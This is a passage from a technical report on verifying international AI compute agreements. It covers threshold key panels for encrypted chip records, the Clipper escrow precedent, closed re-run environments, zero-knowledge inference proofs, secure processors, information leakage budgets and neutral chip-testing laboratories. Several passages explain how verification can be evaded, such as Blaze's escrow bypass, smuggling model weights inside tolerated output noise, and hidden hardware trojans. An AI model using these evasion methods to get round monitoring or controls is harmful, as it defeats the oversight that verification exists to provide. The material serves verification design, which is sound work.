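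Political blocs can also weaken a threshold. Suppose a 3-of-5 panel has two members from the host's bloc, two from the challenger's and one neutral. If each bloc acts together, the neutral member decides every disputed opening. The challenger's bloc could also read the host's records in secret by corrupting only that member.

Most practical experience with such panels comes from elections, and it is discouraging. Benaloh and colleagues write that trustees usually run software from a single supplier and press the buttons they are told to press. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens used devices set up in advance. The administrator then locked these devices in its own safes along with backup copies of the keys, so one office had physical custody of everything, whatever the official threshold was. Swiss Post does better technically because it runs its four keys on four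 different operating systems, but its own experts control all four. The cantons, which generate further keys, may provide more real independence.

A university election in Belgium came closer to what a chip panel would need. Trustees met in person and used laptops with no hard drives or network connections. They started the laptops from CDs, which they later destroyed, and generated keys with a program short enough to review on the spot. Joint key generation needed only a dozen lines of code because every trustee had to take part in decryption. Full threshold schemes involve several rounds of private messages, and even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing their code during a ceremony. Each government on a chip panel could write its own software from a public specification and test it against the others' beforehand.

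Benaloh and colleagues also mention a simple way to set up a 2-of-3 panel without the complicated code. Three trustees sit around a table, and each generates a key and hands a copy to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

### The Clipper precedent

The best-documented government attempt to split decryption keys between official holders is the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the United States announced in 1993. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain a particular chip's key. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two holders as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Each held one component of every chip's key, and one component alone made decryption no easier.

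Officials guarded the key components carefully, according to *Key Escrowing Today* by Smid, who managed the programme, and Denning, one of its outside reviewers. Officers from both holders attended the programming of chips in a secure facility. They made four copies of each component, took them back in tamper-evident packages, and divided them between two safes that each took two people to open. To obtain a key, an agency had to certify its legal authority and give the serial numbers of the chip and of the decryption machine, and a government lawyer had to confirm the wiretap. Officials planned to deliver keys within two hours once the system was automated. When the paper was published in September 1994, no component had been released in a real case.

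The main weakness of Clipper's panel of key holders was that both were in the executive branch. NIST told the Senate that officials were considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. Police could also use a released key to decrypt anything the chip had encrypted, not just one conversation, until they deleted the key. A separate file key for each hour would avoid this.

The user could also defeat the escrow. Each Clipper call began with a data field that let police recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. The researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one that was useless to the police. This took about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes, which was too long for a phone call but feasible for email. A host might similarly submit records that look properly encrypted but can't be opened. The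 monitor should therefore encrypt the readings instead of the host, and the panel should occasionally open a harmless test record from a randomly chosen monitor.

Clipper failed in the market. According to the Crypto Museum, AT&T made the only telephone device that used it, and public opposition and freely available encryption software ended it. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) examined later schemes of this kind, which governments wanted for covert surveillance. Unlike a Clipper user, an AI host would have signed the agreement and would know about every legitimate opening, but it has the same reason to fear an illegitimate one.

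### Three possible panels

A panel can require the host's consent, allow neutral parties to act alone, or require both sides and most of the neutral parties to take part. The numbers below are for three neutral parties, two of whom must agree, with the same 10% risks as before.

| Who must take part | Record unreadable | Secrecy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Host and two of three neutrals | 12.5% | 0.28% |
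| Two of three neutrals | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Host, challenger and two of three neutrals | 21.3% | 0.03% |

A host veto is easy to build, because the private key can be the sum of a host part and a part that the neutrals share. The best argument for it is that powerful states may accept nothing less. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, similarly expect major states to negotiate for a veto over the approval of new rules for AI chips, since a state without one could face others colluding against it. A veto also protects the host if someone bribes or blackmails the neutrals. Even with a host veto, the lodged copy is of some use, because the host can't alter it or claim that a drive failed.

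If the host has a veto, a guilty host will use it. Of the three panels, only neutrals who can act alone can open a record against the host's wishes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the value of an aircraft's black box partly to the fact that someone other than the airline controls when it is opened, which favours the neutrals. An airline that could veto the reading of its own black boxes would be hard to believe after a crash. However, the neutrals would become a permanent target for every intelligence service interested in the host, and small neutral countries may not be able to defend themselves against the largest of these services.

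Requiring both sides' shares gives the best secrecy figure, but the figure is somewhat misleading because the host mostly fears the challenger, who already holds one of the shares. Against the challenger, the panel protects the host no better than a host veto would. The challenger's share does protect against other thieves. It also guarantees that both sides are present at every opening, so neither can later call it staged, and it allows the same rules to apply to each state as host and as challenger. The drawback is that one more party can block an opening or lose a share. Each side could reduce that risk by splitting its own share 2-of-3 among its agencies, which would lower the chance of an unreadable record from 21.3% to 8.2%.

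For the slow readings, the best key holders seem to be neutral parties who can decrypt without anyone else's consent, preferably five, any three of whom can decrypt together. Aarne and Petrie's argument for a veto is weaker here, because a wrongful decryption would reveal a few hours of power and temperature data, whereas a bad rule that a veto would have blocked could cripple a state's whole AI industry. The case would be quite different if the host also deposited its program lists or memory snapshots.

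### When the host refuses

If the host can veto decryption, or if the records never left its building, it can refuse the examination. Baker and colleagues would let others presume a violation when a host refuses, but a refusal is weaker evidence if innocent hosts often refuse too.

Suppose 5% of flagged chips involve a real violation, and 90% of guilty hosts refuse to open their records. If 30% of innocent hosts also refuse, to protect valuable secrets, then a host that refuses has about a 14% chance of being guilty. If only 2% of innocent hosts refuse, the chance is 70%. Refusal is therefore strong evidence only when opening the records would expose little that an innocent host needs to protect. If an agreement demands too much, inspectors won't be able to tell what a refusal means, so it would be better to request six hours of slow readings first.

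The host may also have a legitimate objection to the demand itself. Aarne and Petrie, writing about verification in general, argue that chip owners should always be able to refuse an illegal request. A host could contest a demand before the neutral members within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. If they found the demand proper and the host still refused, the refusal would count against the host. A demand they found improper would count against the challenger, especially if the challenger had made several.

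Treating refusal as a breach in itself is easier to apply than a presumption of guilt, since nobody has to prove what the record contained. But a penalty severe enough to deter a guilty host would punish an innocent host just as heavily for protecting a trade secret.

A host's claim that it has lost its key share is the most awkward answer to handle, but the quarterly tests help here too. If the host passed the test in September and its share went missing in October, two days after the flag, the loss is suspicious. A loss discovered in a routine test, with no flag outstanding, probably isn't.

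### Delays and emergencies

Hosts also have to worry about who will control the keys in the future. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, objected to schemes like Clipper because an untrustworthy government might replace a trustworthy one and immediately recover everyone's keys. They proposed putting each key in a "time capsule" that takes a set amount of computing to open. Trustees hold shares of the capsule and can check, when they receive their shares, that the capsule contains the key. Fewer than t trustees learn nothing, and t or more must still do the computation to recover the key.

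The cryptographer Adi Shamir earlier proposed escrowing most of a key's bits and making the authorities search for the rest. Bellare and Goldwasser pointed out that in some versions the authorities could find the missing bits in advance and recover the key as soon as they received the escrowed ones. With a time capsule, the authorities can't start early because they have nothing to work on until t trustees cooperate.

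For AI records, suppose each capsule protects one chip-hour and takes one machine a day to open. Six machines could open the records of chip 4817's disputed night in a day. Opening all 21.6 million chip-hours that the cluster produces in 90 days would take about 59,000 machine-years. That much work would have deterred most governments in 1996, but a state with 100,000 suitable machines could do it in about seven months. The states in an AI agreement are also the ones with the most computers. Time capsules would make mass opening slow and conspicuous but would not prevent it.

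A waiting period is simpler. The panel publishes each request in its log, and the secure devices wait, say, three days before responding, so the host has time to object. Holders who have extracted their shares from the devices could ignore the wait, but nobody could rush honest holders with uncompromised devices into decrypting.

When the challenger says it can't wait, the holders should keep the threshold and shorten the timetable, with a duty officer for each holder who can respond within hours, as Clipper's designers planned. An emergency key that opened records with fewer holders would be the first target for thieves and dishonest officials. The challenger also rarely needs old records in an emergency. If it fears that a forbidden job is still running, it needs the host to stop the chip, which doesn't require decrypting anything.

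### Changing the holders

Governments change, devices fail and officials retire, so a panel that lasts for years must be able to replace its members. It can do this without changing the public key or re-encrypting old records. The holders jointly generate a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0, and each holder adds the polynomial's value at their assigned number to their existing share.

In the small example, the holders might add the line 0 + 4x, which turns the original line into 7 + 7x. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6, and the key is still 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and later steals holder 3's new share, 6, gets (3 × 10 − 6) / 2 = 12, which wraps to 1, the wrong key. If the panel refreshes its shares every month, a thief has to steal t of them within one month. Brandão and Peralta require designers who submit threshold schemes to NIST to discuss how they would handle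 an attacker who corrupts holders one after another.

To remove a member, the others refresh their shares without that member. To add one, they use a related protocol to compute a share for the newcomer. Both depend on members erasing their old shares. If three former holders in a 3-of-5 panel kept copies from the same month, they could still rebuild the key years later, even after later refreshes. Once any three of the five have erased their shares, the other two can't open anything. In general, n − t + 1 holders can destroy a key by erasing their shares. This gives the host some assurance about expired records, because if the panel creates a new joint key each quarter and erases the old one at the end of the retention period, the host needs to trust only three of the five members to have erased their shares.

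States may fail to agree on a successor when a panel member leaves. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar deadlock over chip rules, where one party could block the whole system by refusing to sign an update. They suggest letting some of the parties extend the existing rules. In the same way, the remaining panel members could continue under the old threshold until the states agree. This works for a 3-of-5 panel until it loses a third member.

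### Encryption that survives quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break ElGamal. NIST has standardized ML-KEM, a quantum-safe method for protecting keys, but not a threshold version of it. NIST's call for threshold schemes includes the encryption at the core of ML-KEM. Brandão and Peralta think a threshold version of the complete ML-KEM that is fully interchangeable with the standard would likely be impractical, because the key holders would have to jointly compute hash functions on secret data, which is slow.

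Work on alternatives is under way. NIST held its third and last round of preview talks in September and October 2026. The proposals include Amber and Adamas, which rely on lattice problems as ML-KEM does, and THQC, a threshold version of HQC, another quantum-safe method NIST plans to standardize. Teams still have to submit full specifications and working code, so a standard is probably years away. NIST had not confirmed the deadlines when the talks ended.

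A panel of five keyholders could use secret sharing, which doesn't rely on any hard mathematical problem, so a quantum computer wouldn't help someone with too few shares. For each hour of readings from a chip, the monitor could pick a random file key, split it into five shares, any three of which can recover it, and encrypt each share to a different holder with ordinary ML-KEM. To read that hour's data, three holders would decrypt their shares and combine them. This assembles the key in one place, but the key opens only one hour of readings from one chip. At about 1.1 KB per encrypted share, the shares for the whole cluster would take up about 120 GB over 90 days, adding about 9% to the size of the readings.

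The drawback is that changing the holders becomes harder. With threshold decryption, a refresh updates one share per holder. In this scheme, each holder has a separate share for every chip-hour, or 21.6 million shares in 90 days, and a departing member can take a private key that decrypts all of its shares. The panel could limit the damage by having holders change their ML-KEM keys every month and erase the old ones when the records expire. The drawback seems acceptable for the slow readings, because a state could start lodging them now and would not have to re-encrypt anything when NIST finishes.

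## Analysing records so that only a finding comes out

Once chip 4817's records are opened, the host and the challenger must still settle who may read them. If the challenger's experts read the program lists, they learn the design of whatever ran. If only the host's experts read them, the challenger has no reason to believe the answer. The proposed solution is to analyse the records in a closed environment, an isolated set of computers that releases only a finding in an agreed form.

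### Inside the closed environment

Cankaya's plan, the most detailed, would put the closed environment inside the host's data centre. Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three racks. The host, the challenger and a third party would each supply one rack, from different suppliers and with different software, and each would trust only its own rack. An examination has six steps.

1. The challenger sends in the hashes of the records it wants examined, over an optical fibre that carries light only inwards.
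2. The host supplies the matching records, its account of what they are, and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Glass splitters give all three racks identical copies.
3. Each rack hashes the records and checks them against the commitments.
4. Each rack re-runs the declared computation and compares its result with the recorded one.
5. Each rack applies the agreed test, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
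6. The racks compare findings. If they agree, the finding leaves over a fibre that a splitter copies to both sides.

The one-way fibre has a laser but no light detector at the sending end, and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. The host also watches the fibre for light travelling the wrong way. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope, because the simplest kind is just two glass strands fused together.

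The outgoing signal needs more care, since the challenger's rack could hide data in the timing or brightness of its pulses. Cankaya would have the host's equipment convert the signal to electrical form and resend it as new light at a time the challenger can't choose. The host might alter the finding on the way, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing light to the challenger's rack, which compares the copy with what it sent.

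Re-running a large model takes fast processors that are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya therefore splits each rack into a small, simple "instructor" and a powerful "executor". The instructor keeps the host's claimed result and gives the executor only the inputs, so the executor can't copy that result and can match it only by doing the computation. For the 2 TB model in the example, each executor would in practice need eight or more accelerators like chip 4817, because seven would hold the model with only 16 GB to spare.

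After an examination, the challenger's rack holds the host's secrets and can't be returned as it is. Cankaya would clean it by filling all its memory with random data, then using a memory challenge to confirm that the random data is all there. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers but hours for solid-state drives, which may also have spare capacity that nobody can erase. The racks should therefore have no drives.

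Nobody has built the whole arrangement. Cankaya thinks ordinary commercial parts would work for most of it, though possibly not for the instructors. Baker and colleagues also want small clusters that both sides can guard, and they list building them as work still to be done.

### Three kinds of failure

An examination can end early because a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. Either problem counts against the host, but it shows only that the host lost, changed or withheld the record, not what ran on the chip.

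The re-run may instead give a different output even though the record is genuine. The host may have declared the wrong settings, the equipment may have a fault, or the workload may not have been what the host claimed. The mismatch justifies an investigation, and the obvious first step is to repeat the run with corrected settings.

If the racks disagree, no finding leaves the host's building, because the disagreement is evidence about the racks, not chip 4817. One rack is faulty or has been sabotaged, and the two sides have to find out which while the suspect rack stays in the building.

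### Why a re-run can give a different answer

Accelerators round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a chip kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel groups, and the grouping depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in progress.

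Matching cards with matching settings produce results that are identical to the last bit, but Cankaya found that switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, where two versions of one routine can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different results.

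The host therefore has to record the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chip processed together at each step. Only the last item changes constantly, and it is a single whole number.

With this information, a party can re-run the work without the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's rounding on ordinary processors, and it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared in one block of a small language model. The simulators in *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduced 100,000 random small matrix multiplications. Imitation is slow, but the closed environment handles few records. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three large server processors at good efficiency, and at least ten times as many with the extra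 computation for imitation. A state could then use processors it made itself instead of its rival's accelerators.

Exact re-runs can also reveal undeclared requests through differences in rounding. If a host declares 16 requests per step but runs 17, its numbers will usually differ slightly from those in the re-run. This test isn't reliable, because some neighbouring request counts gave identical results, and the effect disappeared when the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. A host can also remove these differences by using routines whose results don't depend on the number of requests. Keeping the order of additions fixed has reportedly reduced speed by up to 20%, though the slowdown is smaller with newer compilers.

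Where exact matching is impossible, examiners have to accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to distinguish harmless rounding noise from a real deviation, such as a different model or more heavily compressed weights. But a cheat can hide data within the accepted differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who smuggle out weights inside ordinary answers, and estimates the legitimate variation on models of 3 to 30 billion weights. If the tolerance allowed even 0.01 hidden bits per token, a chip producing 2,000 tokens a second could smuggle out 432,000 bits in six hours, four times the size of the training recipe.

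Training is harder to repeat exactly. Some of its routines add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so two runs of the same job can give different results. Cankaya's measurements and imitation covered only finished models answering queries. Repeatable training routines exist, and an agreement could require them. This seems worthwhile because hidden training is one of the challenger's main fears.

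### Counting the bits

Cankaya cites a design called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. A finding with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, because 2² = 4. The 2 TB model in the example holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so stealing it this way would take eight trillion examinations, or about 15 million years at one a minute.

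A hostile rack can also send information by returning a wrong answer on purpose. This blocks the release, and the challenger learns one bit from whether it was blocked. If the examination then succeeds on a second attempt, the challenger has received up to 3 bits.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a tolerated rate of such faults. With forty examinations a year and no limit, a rack that can sabotage any first attempt can signal 40 bits. If the agreement tolerates three faults, there are 10,701 ways to choose up to three of the forty examinations, or about 13 bits. This is more than three bits because the challenger also learns which examinations failed.

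These numbers are tiny next to the size of the weights, yet Cankaya warns that even a single-digit number of bits can matter when the challenger's machines work directly on models and customers' data. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular foreign ministry asked an AI system about a particular subject. If a rival has narrowed the host's choice of some training method to 1,000 candidates, and each takes a day to test, trial and error would take about 500 days on average. Ten yes-or-no answers would identify the right one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

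So a budget has to limit the questions as well as the size of the answers. The agreement could list a few permitted questions, all about whether a record fits the host's declaration, and let the challenger choose only the chip and the hours. Each answer would count as 2 bits, even if it was expected. Forty examinations would use 80 bits, and three tolerated faults would bring the total to about 93. A limit of 100 bits a year would cap the annual loss at 0.1% of the recipe's 100,000 bits, and the fixed questions would make it hard to use those bits to extract anything valuable. The 100-bit limit is only an illustration, and Cankaya leaves open how much leakage would be acceptable.

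Secret questions would undermine such a budget, because a host can't tell whether a hidden test is really a spying question. But Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that the challenger may need to hide its tests, because some contain dangerous knowledge, such as biological weapons expertise, and because a host that knows a test can prepare for it. This conflict mostly disappears for a flagged chip. The commitments fixed the records before the examination began, so the host gains little from knowing that the racks will re-run them.

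### Lessons from warhead inspection

Arms control engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the radiation it gives off reveals details of its design. Engineers therefore put a device called an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the measurements and displays only a conclusion. One such system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only "go" or "no-go". Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to perform a single fixed operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

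The host worries that such a device might store or transmit the spectrum, while the inspector worries that a hidden trigger might make it display "go" for an empty box. Taking the electronics apart doesn't settle either worry. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture, without adding a component or moving a wire. An electron microscope would probably miss the change.

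A closed environment avoids the need for one machine that both sides trust, but it lets any party's rack block a finding. Its task is also much bigger than that of CIVET and TRIS, which could use simple electronics because they analysed one kind of measurement. The racks may have to run a model with two trillion weights. The protection depends on the racks not sharing a weakness. If all three executors contain accelerators from the same factory, one hidden flaw might affect them all, which is a good reason to do at least one of the re-runs on ordinary processors.

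### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host could prove, for example, that a committed model produced a committed answer from a committed question. It would make the proof on its own machines, and the challenger's computers would never have access to the records.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the host claims that A × B = C, where each is a square table 8,192 numbers wide. Redoing the calculation takes about 550 billion multiplications. The challenger can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 200 million. A wrong C has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check and link them through every layer of the model, while commitments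 and random masking hide A and B.

Making the proof is the computationally demanding part (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), but it is becoming less so. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which handles a much larger model with 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second on one accelerator, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. Proving adds 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

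At that rate, proving everything a 10,000-chip cluster does would take 700,000 to 950,000 more chips. Proving six hours of one chip's work would take 420 to 570 chip-hours, or about a day on 20 chips. Constant proving would therefore require far too many chips, but proving a flagged chip's work is practical, assuming the overhead stays the same for a model five times as large.

Other obstacles are harder to overcome by spending more. FlashProve and Solberg's system, Sable, prove runs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's version picked a different most likely token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A host that served the ordinary model can't prove the run afterwards this way; it would have had to serve the whole-number version from the start. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove ordinary runs,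 but a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of accelerator time.

A proof also has to be designed to hide secrets. FlashProve's proof conceals the weights but Sable's does not, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model. Cankaya adds that standard systems keep the weights secret but require the model's architecture to be public. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times by adding up separately measured operations, not by proving a complete training step.

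Neither a proof nor a re-run shows which chip did the work or whether it did anything else at the same time. A host could compute the declared answers on chip 5000 and use chip 4817 for something forbidden. To rule this out, the examiners need the program list, operation counts and power readings from chip 4817 itself. Cankaya treats proofs as a possible replacement for the closed environment once they mature. That looks plausible for checking declared answers to customers, but less so for investigating unexplained activity on one chip.

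### Commercial secure processors

Makers of ordinary processors and AI chips already sell something like a closed environment. Their secure processors run a program in an area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, encrypt that area's memory, and sign a hash of the loaded software. The challenger could check the signature from abroad to learn which program had examined the records. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

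Harack thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts that it would protect state secrets, because its designers didn't set out to resist a great power. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how much trust the technology requires. The manufacturer certifies the key in each chip, and anyone who can certify keys could sign a false report for any software without having the chip. Outsiders can't check the chip's design or manufacture. The signature covers the software at launch but may miss settings that change its behaviour later. The same machine can also run a second protected program that the first can't detect.

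If a host examines its own chip, the secure processor is also in its building, and researchers have already extracted keys from secure processors under those conditions. In a case between an American and a Chinese party, one side may reject the method solely because of the processor manufacturer's nationality. The method seems adequate for a dispute between a company and its own regulator, and in an international case it could add a layer of protection inside the third party's rack.

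For the most sensitive work, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, with commitments to show that the host has delivered the true records. One shared site would leave fewer places to guard than an environment in every data centre. But the host would have to send its weights there, and for a single flagged chip, using the three racks in its own building is less risky for the host.

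### The six hours

The host says a technician opened chip 4817's case at 02:00, replaced a part and ran diagnostics until 08:00. The agreed question is whether the records fit that account, and the possible answers are yes, no, undetermined and error.

Each rack receives the six hours of program lists, the slow readings and the diagnostic software. It checks the lists and readings against the commitments, then runs the diagnostics and compares their sequence of operations, amounts of data and power draw with the records. If the lists show thousands of repeated steps that update a model's weights, the answer is no. If everything matches, the answer is yes, but that answer is only as reliable as the monitor that made the records, and it doesn't excuse the missing repair notice.

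The result may well fall in between. Suppose five hours match exactly, but from 04:00 to 05:00 the chip ran a memory test on random numbers, and the technician didn't save the starting value needed to regenerate them. The operations and power draw look right, but nobody can reproduce the numbers, and a hidden job disguised as a memory test might look the same. All three racks return "undetermined". Asking about each hour separately would release 12 bits instead of 2 and show that only one hour is in doubt, which seems a good use of a 100-bit budget.

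How much suspicion should remain after an "undetermined" result depends on how often honest hosts get one. Suppose, as before, that 5% of flagged chips involve a real violation, and that the racks return "undetermined" for half of the guilty hosts and a tenth of the innocent ones. The result then raises the chance that this host is guilty from 5% to about 21%. That is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify examining the chip itself.

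A guilty host would aim for an undetermined finding if it had no consequences. The agreement should therefore give the host a fixed period to produce the missing value, and require the chip to go to a laboratory if the host can't. It should also require diagnostic programs to save their starting values automatically, so that the host can't plausibly claim a technician forgot to save them.

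## Neutral testing laboratories

If the host can't produce the missing starting value, chip 4817 goes to a laboratory, and both governments then have to accept its analysts' findings. Two international bodies routinely deal with this problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has laboratories in its member states analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the same with traces of uranium and plutonium. Many of the OPCW's laboratories belong to armies, so it can't assume its analysts are neutral and relies on its procedures instead.

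### Chemical samples

By March 2026 the OPCW had designated 29 laboratories in 24 countries to analyse real samples, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited under an international quality standard, have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent. Once designated, it must take a test every year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

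Four laboratories were under suspension in March. Four, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or a D among their last three grades, and the one in Japan was the army's chemical school. In a proficiency test, one laboratory prepares the samples and another grades the answers. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that participants get six samples and 15 days to find any relevant compounds.

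The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements, requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves an inspected site. The inspected state may keep a portion. A laboratory that invents a result could therefore be contradicted by another, possibly in a country with different allies. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the laboratories work under strict confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW does not reveal which of them worked on a case.

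The OPCW also sends control samples whose contents it knows. A blank contains nothing suspicious, so any detection is a false alarm. A spiked sample contains a known chemical that a competent laboratory should find.

A control sample caused the best-known dispute over a designated laboratory's work. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the OPCW collected its own samples, and its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different substance, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that a precursor of BZ was in a control sample the organisation had prepared, and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

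By that account, the Swiss laboratory had correctly found what the OPCW put in the control sample, but a leak made a successful quality check look like a cover-up. Outsiders had to trust the OPCW about which vial was the control. If the OPCW had given both governments a commitment to its list of controls before sending out the samples, it could have revealed the list afterwards and shown that it had not made up the explanation in response to Lavrov. Spiez is still a designated laboratory, with A grades in its last three tests.

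### Nuclear samples

IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths, which pick up particles too small to see. Each kit holds six to ten cloths, according to the IAEA, so inspectors can take several samples from the same place. When the cloths reach the agency, staff screen them for radioactivity and replace their labels with a code. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how staff then distribute the cloths among the agency's own laboratory and 16 others. According to an older IAEA fact sheet, the scientists don't know which country a sample came from.

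The IAEA's wider network, which also analyses samples of nuclear material, has 26 laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, according to the agency's 2025 report on safeguards. China, Russia and the United States all take part. The agency regularly has the laboratories measure the same things to check how closely their results agree.

*Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) describes how the IAEA mixes blank and spiked cloths with the real ones without telling the laboratories, and has several laboratories measure duplicate samples. If a result conflicts with a state's declaration, the agency does not immediately accuse the state. It may first ask the laboratory to recheck its work, have a stored duplicate analysed, or take new samples.

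### Why chips are harder

Nobody can split a chip between two laboratories and keep a portion for the host, so the laboratories have to examine the same board one after the other. The second receives it in whatever condition the first left it. Both sides should therefore repeat the removal photographs at each handover.

Duplicates have to come from other chips. A sister chip, from the same cluster and production run as the flagged chip, shows what normal wear and repairs look like in that building, but it may share the flagged chip's problem. If the host altered all 10,000 chips, every sister chip would look the same as chip 4817. If it altered 260 of them, three randomly chosen sister chips would all be unaltered about 92% of the time, and the comparison would work.

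A reference chip is one that both sides know to be unaltered. The two sides could draw a few accelerators at random when the cluster is delivered and lock them in a joint vault. This would be safer than getting a chip from the factory, which may be under one side's influence. Ten accelerators, or 0.1% of the cluster, would be enough to allow for some failures. The vault needs at least one board of every version, because makers change suppliers between batches and an unfamiliar capacitor may not be a sign of tampering.

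Tampering also has no fixed signature. In Iraq in 1991, according to the IAEA Bulletin, inspectors found uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, a method thought to be no longer in use. Because altered chips carry no equivalent trace that means the same thing everywhere, a proficiency test for chip laboratories could show only that they find the kinds of tampering the organisers thought of.

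Coded labels also work less well for chips than for the IAEA's samples, because the laboratory will usually know whose chip it has. The IAEA's analysts can't identify a country from a cotton cloth, but a chip's built-in identifier shows which batch it came from, and the maker's sales records probably show who bought it. Some chips, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, reveal their owner's country by their model.

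A testing laboratory does not need to know which chip is under suspicion. Each laboratory could receive eight boards of the same version: the one with chip 4817, three with sister chips, two from the vault, and two that a separate laboratory has secretly altered. Analysts who want to accuse the host would have to pick a board, and might pick one from the vault. Analysts who want to clear the host would have to clear the altered boards too, or guess which they are, and a random guess would identify both one time in 28. Chip 4817's broken enclosure would identify it, so both sides should remove the enclosures from all eight boards beforehand and send the broken one for separate examination.

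### Tests that leave the chip intact

The table lists the main tests in a sensible order. X-rays come last because they can disturb the contents of flash memory.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses | What the laboratory learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Swapped or added parts, fresh solder | Anything inside a package | Board layout |
| Firmware comparison | Altered code in storage | Code that somebody has since removed | Firmware version, settings, event log |
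| Identity checks | A substituted chip | Changes to the genuine chip | Production batch, probably the buyer |
| Electrical, heat and magnetic tests | Short circuits, extra current paths | Parts that stay dormant | Little, if the chip runs only test signals |
| X-ray scan | Added parts, cracks, cut connections | Changes to transistors and the finest wiring | The maker's package design |

None of these tests needs the host's weights, which disappeared when the power went off.

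Visual inspection is cheap and suits chip 4817 well. The host says a technician replaced a part, which requires heating the board and tends to leave residue and solder joints that look different from the factory's. If no part on the board shows such marks, the host's account is doubtful. If one does, its serial number should match the host's purchase records.

To compare firmware, analysts should read the storage directly through its pins without starting the processor, because altered firmware, once running, can return a clean copy in place of itself. If the storage holds 16 MB, they can divide it into 4,096 blocks of 4 KB, hash each one and compare the hashes with the maker's. They learn nothing new from matching blocks and need to open only the ones that differ. Some blocks will always differ because they contain serial numbers and logs. The method's main weakness here is timing, because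 chip 4817 returned to normal at 08:00 and a careful host would have restored the original code by then.

Inspectors can check a chip's identity using more than the signature from the key in its fuses. Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes an identifier that chip factories burn into each die, which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the board without opening the package. Rewriting it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding tiny circuits with an ion beam.

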